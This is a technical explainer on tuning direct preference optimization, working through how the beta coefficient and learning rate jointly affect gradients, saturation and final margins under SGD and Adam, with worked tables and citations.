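# How beta and learning rate interact when tuning direct preference optimization

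## Background: the DPO loss, beta, and how training settings are searched

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on judgments of which of two answers is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model toward answers with high scores. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss function that ordinary gradient-based training can minimise. Developers still have to choose several numbers before training. Two of them, a coefficient called beta and the learning rate, both influence how far the model moves from its starting point, and their effects are hard to separate.

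### The loss

A DPO dataset consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (w and l stand for winner and loser). Training starts with two identical copies of a model, usually the checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. One copy, the reference model, stays frozen while training updates the other.

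A language model gives each token of an answer (a word or piece of a word) a probability, and the log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of the logarithms over its tokens. With π for the trained model and π_ref for the reference model, the margin of a pair is

Δ = [log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)] − [log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)]

The first bracket measures how strongly the trained model favours the preferred answer, and the second measures the same for the reference model. The margin is therefore zero at the start of training and positive once the model has shifted toward the preferred answer. In the notation of Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, the loss on one pair is

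L = −log σ(βΔ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is beta, a positive constant. Training minimises the average of L over the dataset.

Before the first step Δ = 0, so the loss is log 2, about 0.693, whatever the value of beta. Suppose training raises the margin of a pair to 10. The ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's has then grown by a factor of e^10, roughly 22,000, which is a change of only 0.05 in log probability per token if spread over 200 tokens. The loss on this pair is now 0.313 at beta 0.1, but at beta 0.01 it is 0.644, slightly below its starting value.

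The difference matters more at a margin of 50. The gradient weights each pair by σ(−βΔ), which starts at 0.5. With beta at 0.1, a margin of 50 reduces this weight to 0.007, so the pair has almost no further influence on training. This is called saturation. With beta at 0.01, the same pair still has a weight of 0.38. Beta therefore sets how large the margin must be before a pair almost stops influencing training. Beta also multiplies the whole gradient, which ties it to the learning rate.

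The margin Δ does not measure whether the preferred answer has become more likely, because it also grows when both answers lose probability and the rejected one loses more. Lambert describes this as a core issue with DPO in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF.

### Where beta comes from

Beta comes from the RLHF objective, which is to maximise the average reward r(x, y) minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. For a given reward function, Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of this problem, π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). They then assume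 the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which a judge picks y_w over y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference, leaving σ(βΔ). The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. At the optimum, the margin Δ equals the reward difference divided by β, so halving beta doubles the margin. This is why people usually expect a smaller beta to let the model move further from the reference.

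Practical advice follows this reading. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a documentation page for the company's training service, recommends starting with a beta of 0.1 and describes higher values as more conservative. Lambert writes that DPO steps exactly to the solution that beta sets. But the algebra describes the optimum, and it holds the reward function fixed while beta changes. A real run takes a limited number of small steps and may stop well short of any optimum. The loss also has no separate KL term to hold the model at a chosen distance. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. How far a run gets therefore also depends on the optimizer.

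### Learning rates and optimizers

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the program takes a batch of preference pairs, computes the gradient g of their average loss with respect to the model's weights θ, and adjusts the weights. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD) the adjustment is simply

θ ← θ − η g

where η is the learning rate. The batch size is the number of pairs per step. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, but it also means fewer steps in each pass over the data: 64,000 pairs make 1,000 steps at batch size 64 and only 500 at batch size 128.

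The learning rate usually changes during training. During warmup it rises from zero to its peak over the first steps, which keeps early updates small, and many schedules then lower it along a straight line or a cosine curve. Developers normally quote the peak, so two runs reported with the same learning rate can have different learning-rate budgets, meaning the sum of the learning rates over all steps. For example, a run of 1,000 steps with 150 steps of warmup and a peak of 1e-6 (0.000001) has a budget of about 9.25e-4 if the rate then stays at its peak, but 5e-4 if it falls in a straight line to zero.

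Few DPO recipes use plain SGD. The standard choice is Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed to give every weight its own step size, or its close variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m of the gradient and v of the squared gradient. After correcting both for their start at zero, it makes the update

θ ← θ − η · m / (√v + ε)

with ε a tiny constant, 1e-8 by default, that prevents division by zero. Because the gradient appears above and below the line, a constant factor in the loss largely cancels, beta's included. The step for each weight is roughly bounded by η itself. (Adam's two averaging constants are called β₁ and β₂, by default 0.9 and 0.999. They have nothing to do with DPO's beta.)

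AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step and isn't divided by √v. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) recommends trying AdamW with a decaying learning rate. RMSprop, an older optimizer, also divides by a running estimate of gradient size, but it lacks Adam's correction for starting the averages at zero.

DPO works at much lower learning rates than SFT. According to Lambert, DPO was published in May 2023 but not widely adopted until later, partly because people first had to find this out. For example, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) used a learning rate of 3e-5 for SFT and centred its DPO search on rates between 1e-6 and 4e-6.

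### Sweeps, two-stage searches and joint grids

Nobody can calculate the best beta or learning rate in advance, so developers try several values and compare the results. How they arrange the trials determines what they can conclude.

A one-dimensional sweep varies one setting and holds the others fixed. For example, the DPO baseline in *SP^2DPO* (2026) is the best of three runs per model, at beta 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A two-stage search sweeps one setting, fixes it at its best value, and then sweeps the other. A joint grid tests every combination of the chosen values. Mahadik and colleagues ran one for each of five model sizes, and all five grids included the same three learning rates and three betas. The table below uses these shared values, but its scores are invented (higher is better).

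| | Learning rate 1e-6 | Learning rate 2e-6 | Learning rate 4e-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta 0.01 | 50 | 54 | 61 |
| Beta 0.02 | 53 | 57 | 55 |
| Beta 0.04 | 56 | 52 | 47 |

The best beta can depend on the learning rate. For example, increasing beta might give scores of 50, 53 and 56 at a learning rate of 1e-6, but 61, 55 and 47 at 4e-6. Two developers who each tested only one of these learning rates would reach opposite conclusions about whether a larger beta is better, even though both read their results correctly.

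The two-stage search does not find the best setting for the first developer. After choosing beta 0.04, she tries the other two learning rates, gets 52 and 47, and returns to 1e-6 with a final score of 56. After five runs, she has a setting that she can't improve by changing only beta or only the learning rate, but the best setting is in the opposite corner of the table. Only the full grid of nine runs is certain to include it. These numbers are made up, and the table could as easily have paired small betas with small learning rates. If the best beta were the same in every column, sweeping beta at a single learning rate would be enough to find it.

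A sweep that needs less compute is attractive because DPO experiments can use so much of it. Mahadik and colleagues estimate that their completed DPO runs took about 8,454 hours on H100 GPUs, plus 3,395 hours for evaluation. A grid also finds only the best of the values it includes. When the best value lies on the edge of the grid, as 61 does here, the true optimum may lie outside it, so they advise extending the range before interpreting the result.

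### How runs are scored

The "best" run depends on the yardstick, and five of these come up repeatedly in work on DPO.

- Validation loss is the DPO loss on preference pairs kept out of training. It depends on beta and the margin only through their product, so beta 0.1 with a margin of 10 gives the same loss as beta 0.01 with a margin of 100. Kruzhilov concludes that loss values are not comparable across betas.
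- KL divergence from the reference is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over answers that the trained model generates. It measures movement, which may be for better or worse. Some authors sum it over the whole answer and others give it per token, and the two kinds of figure cannot be set side by side.
- AlpacaEval is the percentage of prompts on which a judge, itself a language model, prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. Its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's liking for long answers.
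- MT-Bench is a set of multi-turn chat questions on which a judge model grades the answers, usually from 1 to 10.
- Elo is a rating computed from many pairwise contests, as in chess. DPO added 176 points to a 4-billion-parameter model in the experiments of Mahadik and colleagues, which corresponds to a 73.3% chance of beating the SFT checkpoint in a single comparison.

Validation loss takes the least compute of the five, since it needs no generated text or judge. But Mahadik and colleagues found that it correlated only weakly with scores on downstream benchmarks, and they advise against using it alone to choose a configuration.

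### The original defaults

The first published settings for DPO are in Appendix B of the 2023 paper. Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1, a batch size of 64 and RMSprop with a learning rate of 1e-6, warmed up linearly over 150 steps. For summarising Reddit posts, they raised beta to 0.5 and kept the other settings. They presented the small need for tuning as one of DPO's merits, and said of the summarisation results that they "did not meaningfully tune" beta, so DPO might do better still. In a separate experiment on generating positive film reviews, they tried beta values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, but they don't describe changing the learning rate as well.

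These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, though 0.1 is still a common starting point. The method of choosing them has lasted longer. Suppose someone repeats the summarisation run at beta 0.1 and at beta 0.5, both with a learning rate of 1e-6, and the second model scores higher. A beta of 0.5 may strike a better balance between fitting the preferences and staying near the reference model. Or it may only have changed the effective size of the updates, and the run at 0.1 would have scored as well at another learning rate. Both explanations fit the scores, so a result for one beta is hard to interpret if nobody tuned the learning rate with it.

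## How beta scales the gradient under plain gradient descent

Beta changes the size of the training steps as well as the shape of the loss, because it is a factor in the gradient. On one pair the loss is −log σ(βΔ). The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and z = βΔ changes by β for each unit of Δ, so by the chain rule

∂L/∂Δ = −β σ(−βΔ)

The minus sign means that gradient descent raises the margin. The beta in front multiplies every pair's gradient by the same amount, as a learning rate would. The beta inside the sigmoid sets the margin at which a pair saturates.

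The gradient with respect to the model's parameters θ is −β σ(−βΔ) ∇Δ, where ∇Δ = ∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x). The reference model is frozen, so it contributes nothing to ∇Δ. Rafailov and colleagues derive this formula and point out that the sigmoid gives more weight to pairs that the model orders wrongly. When they removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. Changing the learning rate can compensate for the β in front of the sigmoid, but not for the β inside it.

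### The first step and the later ones

Training starts at Δ = 0, where the sigmoid is 1/2 and the gradient is −β/2. SGD multiplies this gradient by the learning rate η, so the first step depends on beta and η only through their product, ηβ. Halving beta therefore has the same effect on that step as halving the learning rate. The initial gradients that Kruzhilov logged are proportional to beta to within about 2%.

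The gradient starts with size 0.05 at beta 0.1 and 0.005 at beta 0.01. After lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01, making the learning rate ten times as large restores the original first step. The table compares the same two betas at larger margins. Its last column is the step at beta 0.01 with the tenfold learning rate, divided by the step at beta 0.1 with the original rate.

| Margin Δ | Gradient size at beta 0.1 | Gradient size at beta 0.01 | Step ratio with tenfold learning rate |
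|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.0048 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.0047 | 0.0043 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 0.00067 | 0.0038 | 56 |

Matching ηβ when lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 reproduces the early steps of the original run but not the later ones. At a margin of 30, the pair has nearly saturated at beta 0.1 but has barely begun to saturate at beta 0.01. The two gradients are almost equal at that point, so the tenfold learning rate that compensates for the smaller beta makes the steps about nine times too large.

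At the same learning rate, a beta of 0.01 gives a larger gradient than a beta of 0.1 once the margin Δ passes about 31. At any positive margin, the gradient size β σ(−βΔ) rises with beta to a peak and then falls. Setting the derivative with respect to beta to zero gives βΔ = 1 + e^(−βΔ), so the peak is at βΔ ≈ 1.28. At a margin of 30, a beta of about 0.043 gives the largest gradient, roughly twice the size of the gradient at 0.1 or 0.01.

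A pair has a negative margin when the model has moved toward the rejected answer. A larger beta always strengthens the gradient on such a pair, because it increases both the factor in front and the sigmoid. *ξ-DPO* (2026) studies a related loss that uses log-probabilities per token, has no reference model and subtracts a target γ from βΔ. It finds that a larger beta also strengthens the updates on pairs with a negative gap there, and makes them fade faster on pairs with a large positive gap.

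Kruzhilov derives the same factor of beta in the gradient of any preference loss of the form −log F(βΔ), where F is the cumulative distribution of the noise in annotators' judgments. IPO, a variant of DPO, is an exception. Its squared loss pulls the margin toward 1/(2β), and its gradient at Δ = 0 is −1/β, so a smaller beta makes the first step larger.

### Matching two runs

To see what happens after the first step, we need to know how far each step moves the margin. Let g be the length of the vector ∇Δ, usually called the Jacobian norm, which measures how sensitive the margin is to the weights. An SGD step on one pair moves the weights along ∇Δ by a distance of η β σ(−βΔ) g. Multiplying by the sensitivity g gives the change in the margin, to first order in η:

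Δ grows by η g² β σ(−βΔ)

This result agrees with the update in Appendix K of Kruzhilov. It assumes small steps, a single preference pair and plain SGD without gradient clipping (a cap on the gradient's length), and it doesn't hold for Adam. While βΔ is small, the margin Δ grows by about ηβg²/2 per step, so two runs with the same ηβ initially raise Δ at the same speed.

But the loss depends on βΔ. Multiplying the update by β and writing u for βΔ gives

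u grows by η β² g² σ(−u)

Beta and the learning rate now appear only as the product ηβ². If g is constant, u follows the same path in any two runs with equal ηβ², so their loss curves coincide. Their margins still differ throughout by the ratio of the two betas.

The difference between the two kinds of matching can be large. When the steps are small, the update has the solution u + e^u − 1 = ηβ²g²t after t steps. The next table applies this to a single pair with constant g. It shows how far three runs at beta 0.01 get in the number of steps that a run at beta 0.1 takes to reach a margin of 30.

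| Beta | Learning rate | Same as in the top row | First change in Δ (top row = 1) | Δ | βΔ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | η | | 1 | 30 | 3 | 0.049 |
| 0.01 | η | η | 0.1 | 11 | 0.11 | 0.641 |
| 0.01 | 10η | ηβ | 1 | 86 | 0.86 | 0.354 |
| 0.01 | 100η | ηβ² | 10 | 300 | 3 | 0.049 |

Holding ηβ fixed gives the run at beta 0.01 almost three times the margin and a much higher loss. Holding ηβ² fixed makes the losses match, but that run's margin is then ten times as large from the beginning. No learning rate makes both Δ and βΔ match.

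Kruzhilov states in Appendix H that matching ηβ is necessary, though not sufficient, for two loss curves to overlap. Under the update in Appendix K, however, the curves overlap when ηβ² matches. With ηβ matched, βΔ becomes larger in the run with the larger beta, and if nothing stops either run, the difference approaches the logarithm of the ratio of the betas, about 0.69 for a factor of two. Kruzhilov removes this difference in Appendix H by also assuming that noise overwhelms progress at a value of βΔ that depends on η and β only through ηβ. The run with the larger beta stalls at that value, and the other run then reaches it. Most of the matched pairs of runs in the appendix ended with nearly equal losses, but explaining this requires the noise assumption as well as the matched product.

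The ηβ² rule is older than DPO. Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues derived it in *Temperature check* (2020) for classifiers that multiply their outputs by a constant β before computing the loss. When they plotted learning curves against ηβ² times training time, the curves for different β coincided early on, provided the scaled outputs started at the same values. DPO meets this condition because Δ starts at zero. The curves for small β diverged from the common curve first.

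However, Agarwala and colleagues found that the best learning rate for one of their image classifiers scaled as 1/β, which keeps ηβ fixed. They suggest that the best rate takes a network out of its initial, nearly linear phase as fast as possible without making training unstable. They trained that network from scratch, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuning a language model. Still, it suggests that the learning rate that reproduces a loss curve may not give the best model.

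A small β leaves the curve first because the weights move further during training. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) study a model whose output starts at zero and is multiplied by a constant α, with the loss divided by α². DPO fits this description if the margin is the output and β is α. Dividing the loss by β² is equivalent under SGD to making the learning rate proportional to 1/β². They prove that the weights move a distance of order 1/α in a fixed training time, so a model with large α stays close to its linear approximation, in which g never changes.

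The numbers above show the same thing. To reach βΔ = 3, a run needs a margin of 30 at beta 0.1 and 300 at beta 0.01. At the smaller beta, the weights must move roughly ten times as far, so g can change more. The theorem doesn't say which betas are large enough for a language model. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) uses the same scaling in practice. It sets the learning rate proportional to 1/α² and subtracts the network's initial output, much as DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities. It notes that without the rescaling, networks with small α take too long to train and the learning rate is too high for those with large α.

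### Where a run stops

On a single pair that always has the same label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin is optimal. Something else has to end the growth. Kruzhilov assumes that training on the pair is effectively over once the margin grows by no more than some small amount ε per step. Setting the update η g² β σ(−βΔ) equal to ε and dividing by ηg² gives

β σ(−βΔ) = τ, where τ = ε/(ηg²)

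Here τ is the smallest gradient that still has a noticeable effect. Since σ(−βΔ) = 1/(1 + e^(βΔ)), the condition becomes 1 + e^(βΔ) = β/τ, and the margin at which training stops is

Δ* = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1)

This formula has three regimes. The gradient is largest at the start, so if β is 2τ or less, it never exceeds τ and the model learns nothing. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above 2τ, the stopping margin rises steeply to a peak at β ≈ 4.6τ, then declines, eventually in proportion to log(β/τ)/β.

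The peak follows from the turning point at βΔ ≈ 1.28. The beta that carries a pair furthest still gives a gradient of τ at the largest possible margin, so no other beta can give a larger gradient at that margin. At the turning point, the sigmoid is 0.218, so β = τ/0.218, or 4.59τ, and the stopping margin is 0.278/τ.

A smaller beta therefore lets the model move further, as is commonly expected, only when beta is above the peak. Even there, the effect is weaker than the optimum suggests. With τ at 0.001, reducing beta from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the stopping margin from 46 to 220, a factor of 4.8 rather than the ten given by the 1/β rule.

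The learning rate η affects the peak through τ. If ε and g are fixed, doubling η halves τ, which halves the beta at the peak and doubles the peak's height. The table uses an invented value of τ to show the effect.

| Beta | Stopping margin at η (τ = 0.001) | Stopping margin at 2η (τ = 0.0005) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0023 | 114 | 557 |
| 0.0046 | 278 | 457 |
| 0.01 | 220 | 294 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 53 |

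Doubling the learning rate raises the margin almost fivefold at beta 0.0023, but by only 15% at beta 0.1. In a sweep over beta, the model would move furthest at 0.0046 with the lower learning rate and at 0.0023 with the higher one.

The exact halving depends on ε staying fixed, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. SGD multiplies gradient noise by η, so if noise from random batch selection sets the floor, ε grows with η, τ stays the same, and the peak doesn't move. A third possibility is that the run ends before it reaches any floor. The solution for u then gives the largest final margin at exactly βΔ = 2, and the beta at the peak is proportional to 1/√η, so doubling the learning rate lowers it by about 29%. Kruzhilov uses τ to cover noise, learning rate decay and the limited number of steps together, so the formula alone isn't enough to determine which of these scalings applies.

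The limited number of steps probably matters a good deal. According to Appendix K, reaching the stopping margin takes a learning-rate budget of

[log(β/τ − 1) + β/τ − 2] / (g²β²)

In the sweep to which Kruzhilov fitted the formula, the peak lay near beta 0.0025, τ was about 6.4e-4, and g was about 250 at the start. These values imply a required budget of 7.7, but the runs had only 0.91, so by this estimate they ended long before they could reach the stopping margin. The same seems true in the dead zone. At beta 0.0005, inside that zone, the mean margin on held-out pairs still reached 16, close to the 14 that steady growth of ηβg²/2 per step would produce with that budget. Kruzhilov warns that the threshold model applies only when training saturates before the run ends. Without a noise floor, the margin still rises and falls with beta, but the location of the peak follows a different rule.

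### What a single pair with constant g leaves out

In practice g isn't constant. In the same experiments, the estimate of g rose from about 250 to between 360 and 370 by the end of the first epoch (one pass over the data). Because g is squared in the update, the margin then grows about twice as fast for the same gradient. The estimate is the length of the average of ∇Δ over a batch. Pairs that pull the weights in different directions partly cancel in that average, so the estimate doesn't measure the sensitivity of a typical pair.

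A real batch also lets pairs affect one another. With B pairs in a batch, the margin of pair k grows by

(ηβ/B) Σ_i σ(−βΔ_i) K_ki

where K_ki is the inner product of ∇Δ for pairs k and i. When this is negative, a step that helps pair i lowers the margin of pair k. The ηβ² rule survives the change. Multiplying by β again leaves ηβ² as the only place where the two settings appear, so if every K_ki stays constant and the batches come in the same order, all the values of βΔ follow the same paths. The stopping margin doesn't generalise so easily, because a pair that has saturated can still move when other pairs do.

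A single pair with one label also cannot represent disagreement between annotators. Suppose they prefer y_w with probability p. The average gradient is then −β[p − σ(βΔ)], which is zero at βΔ = log(p/(1 − p)). With p at 0.75, the optimal margin Δ is about 11 at beta 0.1 and 110 at beta 0.01. If a run reached this optimum, its margin would follow the usual 1/β rule, and the learning rate would affect only how soon it got there. Most datasets label each pair only once, but conflicting labels on similar pairs can have much the same effect.

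KL divergence depends on all the answers the model might generate, so a prediction about the margin doesn't by itself predict KL divergence. The two rose and fell together over much of the sweep, but Kruzhilov doesn't claim that they must.

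## What Adam changes

Under SGD, the first DPO step depends on beta and the learning rate only through their product. But nearly all DPO runs use Adam, AdamW or RMSprop, which divide out the beta in front of the gradient, so the learning rate alone sets how far the weights move. The effect of beta still depends on the learning rate, because beta also appears inside the sigmoid and affects when it saturates.

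### How the beta in front cancels

For one pair, the gradient is βh, where h = −σ(−βΔ)∇Δ. For a batch, h is the average of this expression over the pairs. In Appendix B, Kruzhilov follows βh through Adam's two running averages. Beta is the same at every step, so the average of the gradient, m, is β times the average of h, written m_h. In the same way, v is β² times v_h, the average of h². The step is therefore

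η · βm_h / (√(β²v_h) + ε) = η · m_h / (√v_h + ε/β)

Outside h, beta now appears only in ε/β, where ε is the small constant in Adam's denominator, not the stopping threshold from the SGD analysis. The argument goes back to Kingma and Ba, who pointed out that multiplying every gradient by c also multiplies both m and √v by c, so their ratio doesn't change. Beta also cancels in RMSprop, which uses the current gradient in place of m.

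Adam exactly cancels a factor multiplying the gradient only if ε is zero and the factor stays constant over the whole run. *Unit Scaling* (2023), a paper on training networks with low-precision numbers, states this condition. The beta in front of the DPO gradient is constant, but the sigmoid shrinks as the margins grow, so Adam can cancel it only in part.

*Understanding AdamW through Proximal Methods and Scale-Freeness* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls an optimizer scale-free if multiplying any coordinate of all the gradients by a positive constant leaves its path unchanged. The paper found that AdamW is still almost scale-free with the small ε used in practice. Its experiments were on image classifiers, but the algebra is the same for DPO.

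The cancellation also makes learning rates for SGD and Adam hard to compare. Kruzhilov's main SGD sweep used a peak of 2e-4, while some of his AdamW runs used 5e-7. Judging from his gradient logs, an SGD step at the peak rate initially moves a typical weight by about 4e-8 at beta 0.01, and a tenth as far at beta 0.001. An AdamW step at a rate of 5e-7 can move a weight by up to 5e-7 at either beta.

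### When ε matters

The two terms in Adam's denominator are equal when beta is

β_crit = ε / RMS(h)

where RMS(h) is the root mean square of h over the trained weights, used here as a single estimate of √v_h. At this beta, the step is half its full size. More generally, it is β/(β + β_crit) of its full size, so a run needs a beta of at least nine times β_crit to lose no more than 10%. Far below β_crit, the step is roughly ηβm_h/ε, which is proportional to beta as it is under SGD.

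Kruzhilov estimates the threshold from the gradient norm G, which training software routinely logs. Dividing G by the run's beta gives the length of h, and dividing that by √d, where d is the number of trained weights, gives RMS(h), so β_crit ≈ εβ√d/G. He applied this to two AdamW runs that used the default ε of 1e-8 and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF are public preference datasets.

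| Model and dataset | d | Beta | G, early and late | β_crit, early and late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, UltraFeedback | 33.0 million | 1e-6 | 8.9e-5, 1.3e-3 | 6.5e-7, 4.4e-8 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B, HH-RLHF | 13.5 million | 1e-5 | 3.4e-5, 0.20 | 1.1e-5, 1.8e-9 |

The threshold falls during training because h grows as the model moves, by a factor of about 15 in the Qwen run and nearly 6,000 in the Mamba-2 run. ε therefore matters most at the start. Both runs began close to their thresholds, which helps explain why AdamW barely moved the model at such tiny betas.

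The effect is negligible for the betas people normally use, from 0.01 to 0.2. At beta 0.01, the higher of the two early thresholds reduces the step by about 0.1%, and the lower one by less than 0.01%. Raising beta from 0.01 to 0.2 therefore changes the initial step size by about 0.1% at most. According to Kruzhilov, this is why the coupling between beta and step size routinely goes unnoticed.

These estimates come from only two LoRA runs and average over all the trained weights. A weight with an unusually small gradient has a higher threshold, though it probably contributes little to the margin. Training all of a model's weights would increase √d, but also the length of h. Even if the Qwen threshold were a hundred times higher, it would be only 6.5e-5.

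### The coupling that remains

Since a weight moves by at most about η per step, the margin grows per step by at most about η times the sum of |∂Δ/∂θ_j| over all the weights θ_j. Beta doesn't appear in this bound. Two runs with the same learning rate and different betas should therefore take almost the same steps at first, and their margins should grow at almost the same rate. The margins start to differ once they are of order 1/β, which is 10 at beta 0.1 and 100 at beta 0.01.

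How soon that happens depends on the learning rate. Suppose a run raises the margin of a typical pair to 30. At beta 0.01, the sigmoid factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.43, so the pair still contributes almost as much to the gradient as at the start. At beta 0.1, the factor has fallen to 0.05. The table gives the same calculation for other learning rates, assuming the margin is proportional to the learning rate.

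| Learning rate | Margin Δ | Sigmoid factor at beta 0.01 | Sigmoid factor at beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| η/10 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| η | 30 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 3η | 90 | 0.29 | 0.0001 |

The last entry is too low, since saturation would slow the growth of the margin well before it reached 90. Still, someone who compared the two betas at the lowest learning rate would see similar runs and might conclude that beta hardly matters, even though the runs would differ greatly at the higher rates.

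Kruzhilov's logs allow a rough estimate of how fast the average margin grows. For Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, the sum of |∂Δ/∂θ_j| for the average margin of a batch was initially about 540,000. At a learning rate of 5e-7, an Adam step can raise that average by at most 0.27. Real steps achieve less because the gradients from successive batches point in partly different directions. If they achieve a tenth of the maximum, which is only a guess, the average margin reaches 10 after about 370 steps and 100 after about 3,700. A run of 1,000 steps would then end well into saturation at beta 0.1 but not at beta 0.01.

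Under Adam, the product of learning rate and beta, ηβ, sets how fast a run approaches saturation, and η sets the step size. The margin Δ initially grows at a speed proportional to η, so βΔ grows at a speed proportional to ηβ. If ∇Δ stays constant for every pair, Adam's ε is negligible and there is no weight decay, two runs with the same ηβ and the same batches follow the same path in βΔ. Their loss curves then coincide, but their margins differ by the ratio of the two betas. Under SGD, the loss curves coincide when the runs have the same ηβ².

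This result is an inference from the update rule. Kruzhilov's pairs of runs with matched ηβ all used SGD, so they don't test it. The result also assumes that ∇Δ is constant, which is a strong assumption at small betas under both Adam and SGD.

Adam should also change how the final margin depends on beta. Under SGD, Kruzhilov's threshold model gives a dead zone at small betas and a peak above it. He argues in Appendix G that Adam largely removes both. If training effectively stops when the sigmoid factor σ(−βΔ) falls to some fixed value s, the stopping margin is

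Δ* = (1/β) log((1 − s)/s)

which always increases as beta decreases. But a run has to be long enough to get there. With a small learning-rate budget, the final margin hardly depends on beta. With a large budget, it approaches the 1/β rule.

Another experiment by Kruzhilov gives this some indirect support. He trained Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3 with Adam and a modified loss that equals the DPO loss divided by beta, apart from a constant. Among the betas he tried, the models trained at 0 and 0.002 favoured the preferred answers most strongly on held-out pairs, and the model trained at 0.015 favoured them least. Adam cancels a constant factor in the loss, so at 0.002 and 0.015 ordinary DPO should behave nearly the same as the modified loss.

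### Which pairs dominate the batch

Saturation shrinks the gradient, and Adam partly undoes this as well. If every pair's sigmoid factor falls by the same proportion, h does too. Both m_h and √v_h eventually shrink with it, and the step recovers. The recovery is slow because, with the default settings, m averages over roughly the last ten gradients and v over roughly the last thousand.

For example, suppose the sigmoid factor of every pair falls in a straight line from 0.5 to 0.05 over 1,000 steps and nothing else changes. SGD's updates would shrink to a tenth of their original size, and Adam's to about a fifth. If the same decline took 5,000 steps, Adam's would shrink only to about a third. Many DPO runs are short enough that Adam removes only part of the shrinkage.

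Adam cannot undo a change in the relative weight of different pairs, because it rescales each coordinate of the gradient after the program has averaged over the batch. Suppose a batch contains one pair with a margin of 30 and another with a margin of −5. At beta 0.01 their sigmoid factors are 0.43 and 0.51, so they have similar influence. At beta 0.1 the factors are 0.05 and 0.62, so the pair the model gets wrong counts about 13 times as much. *ξ-DPO* distinguishes two effects of beta, gradient scale and sample weighting, and only the weighting remains under Adam.

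Uneven weights on the pairs also make the gradient noisier. According to *Dissecting Adam* (2017), the sign of the gradient determines the direction in which Adam moves each parameter, and an estimate of the gradient's relative variance determines how far. Suppose 56 of the 64 pairs in a batch have a sigmoid factor of 0.05 and the other eight have 0.5. If the pairs are otherwise alike, their average gradient is about as noisy, relative to its size, as an average over 22 equally weighted pairs. Adam should then take smaller steps. A larger beta could therefore slow training after saturation begins, even where the uniform shrinkage cancels. No experiment described here isolates this effect in DPO.

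DPO's loss has the same form as the logistic loss used to train linear classifiers. When such a classifier can separate the data perfectly, the gradients shrink toward zero but never vanish, and plain gradient descent approaches the classifier with the widest margin very slowly, with an error of order 1/log t after t steps. According to results collected in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), normalized gradient descent, which divides each gradient by its length, reduces the error to order 1/t. Normalization can therefore let training keep making progress long after plain gradient descent has almost stalled.

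*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that, without ε, Adam tends toward the classifier that maximises the margin relative to the largest weight, whereas gradient descent maximises it relative to the Euclidean length of all the weights. With a fixed positive ε, the gradients eventually become so small that ε dominates the denominator of Adam's update, and Adam ends up at the same classifier as gradient descent.

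A DPO run is unlikely to reach the point where ε/β equals √v_h. At beta 0.1, using Kruzhilov's early estimate for Qwen3-4B and assuming ∇Δ doesn't change, every pair would first have to reach a margin of about 126.

### Settings that could bring beta back

Raising ε is the most direct way to restore the dependence on beta, because β_crit is proportional to ε. Some DPO recipes do this; *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) used AdamW with an ε of 1e-5, a thousand times the default, at beta 0.05 and a learning rate of 3e-7. The next table applies Kruzhilov's early estimates of h to larger values of ε and gives the step as a percentage of its full size.

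| ε | Qwen3-4B, beta 0.01 | Qwen3-4B, beta 0.1 | Mamba-2, beta 0.01 | Mamba-2, beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-8 | 99.99% | above 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1e-6 | 99.4% | 99.9% | 90% | 99% |
| 1e-5 | 94% | 99.4% | 48% | 90% |

With ε at 1e-5, lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 would nearly halve the size of the first steps for Mamba-2 but make little difference for Qwen3-4B. A developer can check whether ε matters for a given model by computing β_crit from the logged gradient norm.

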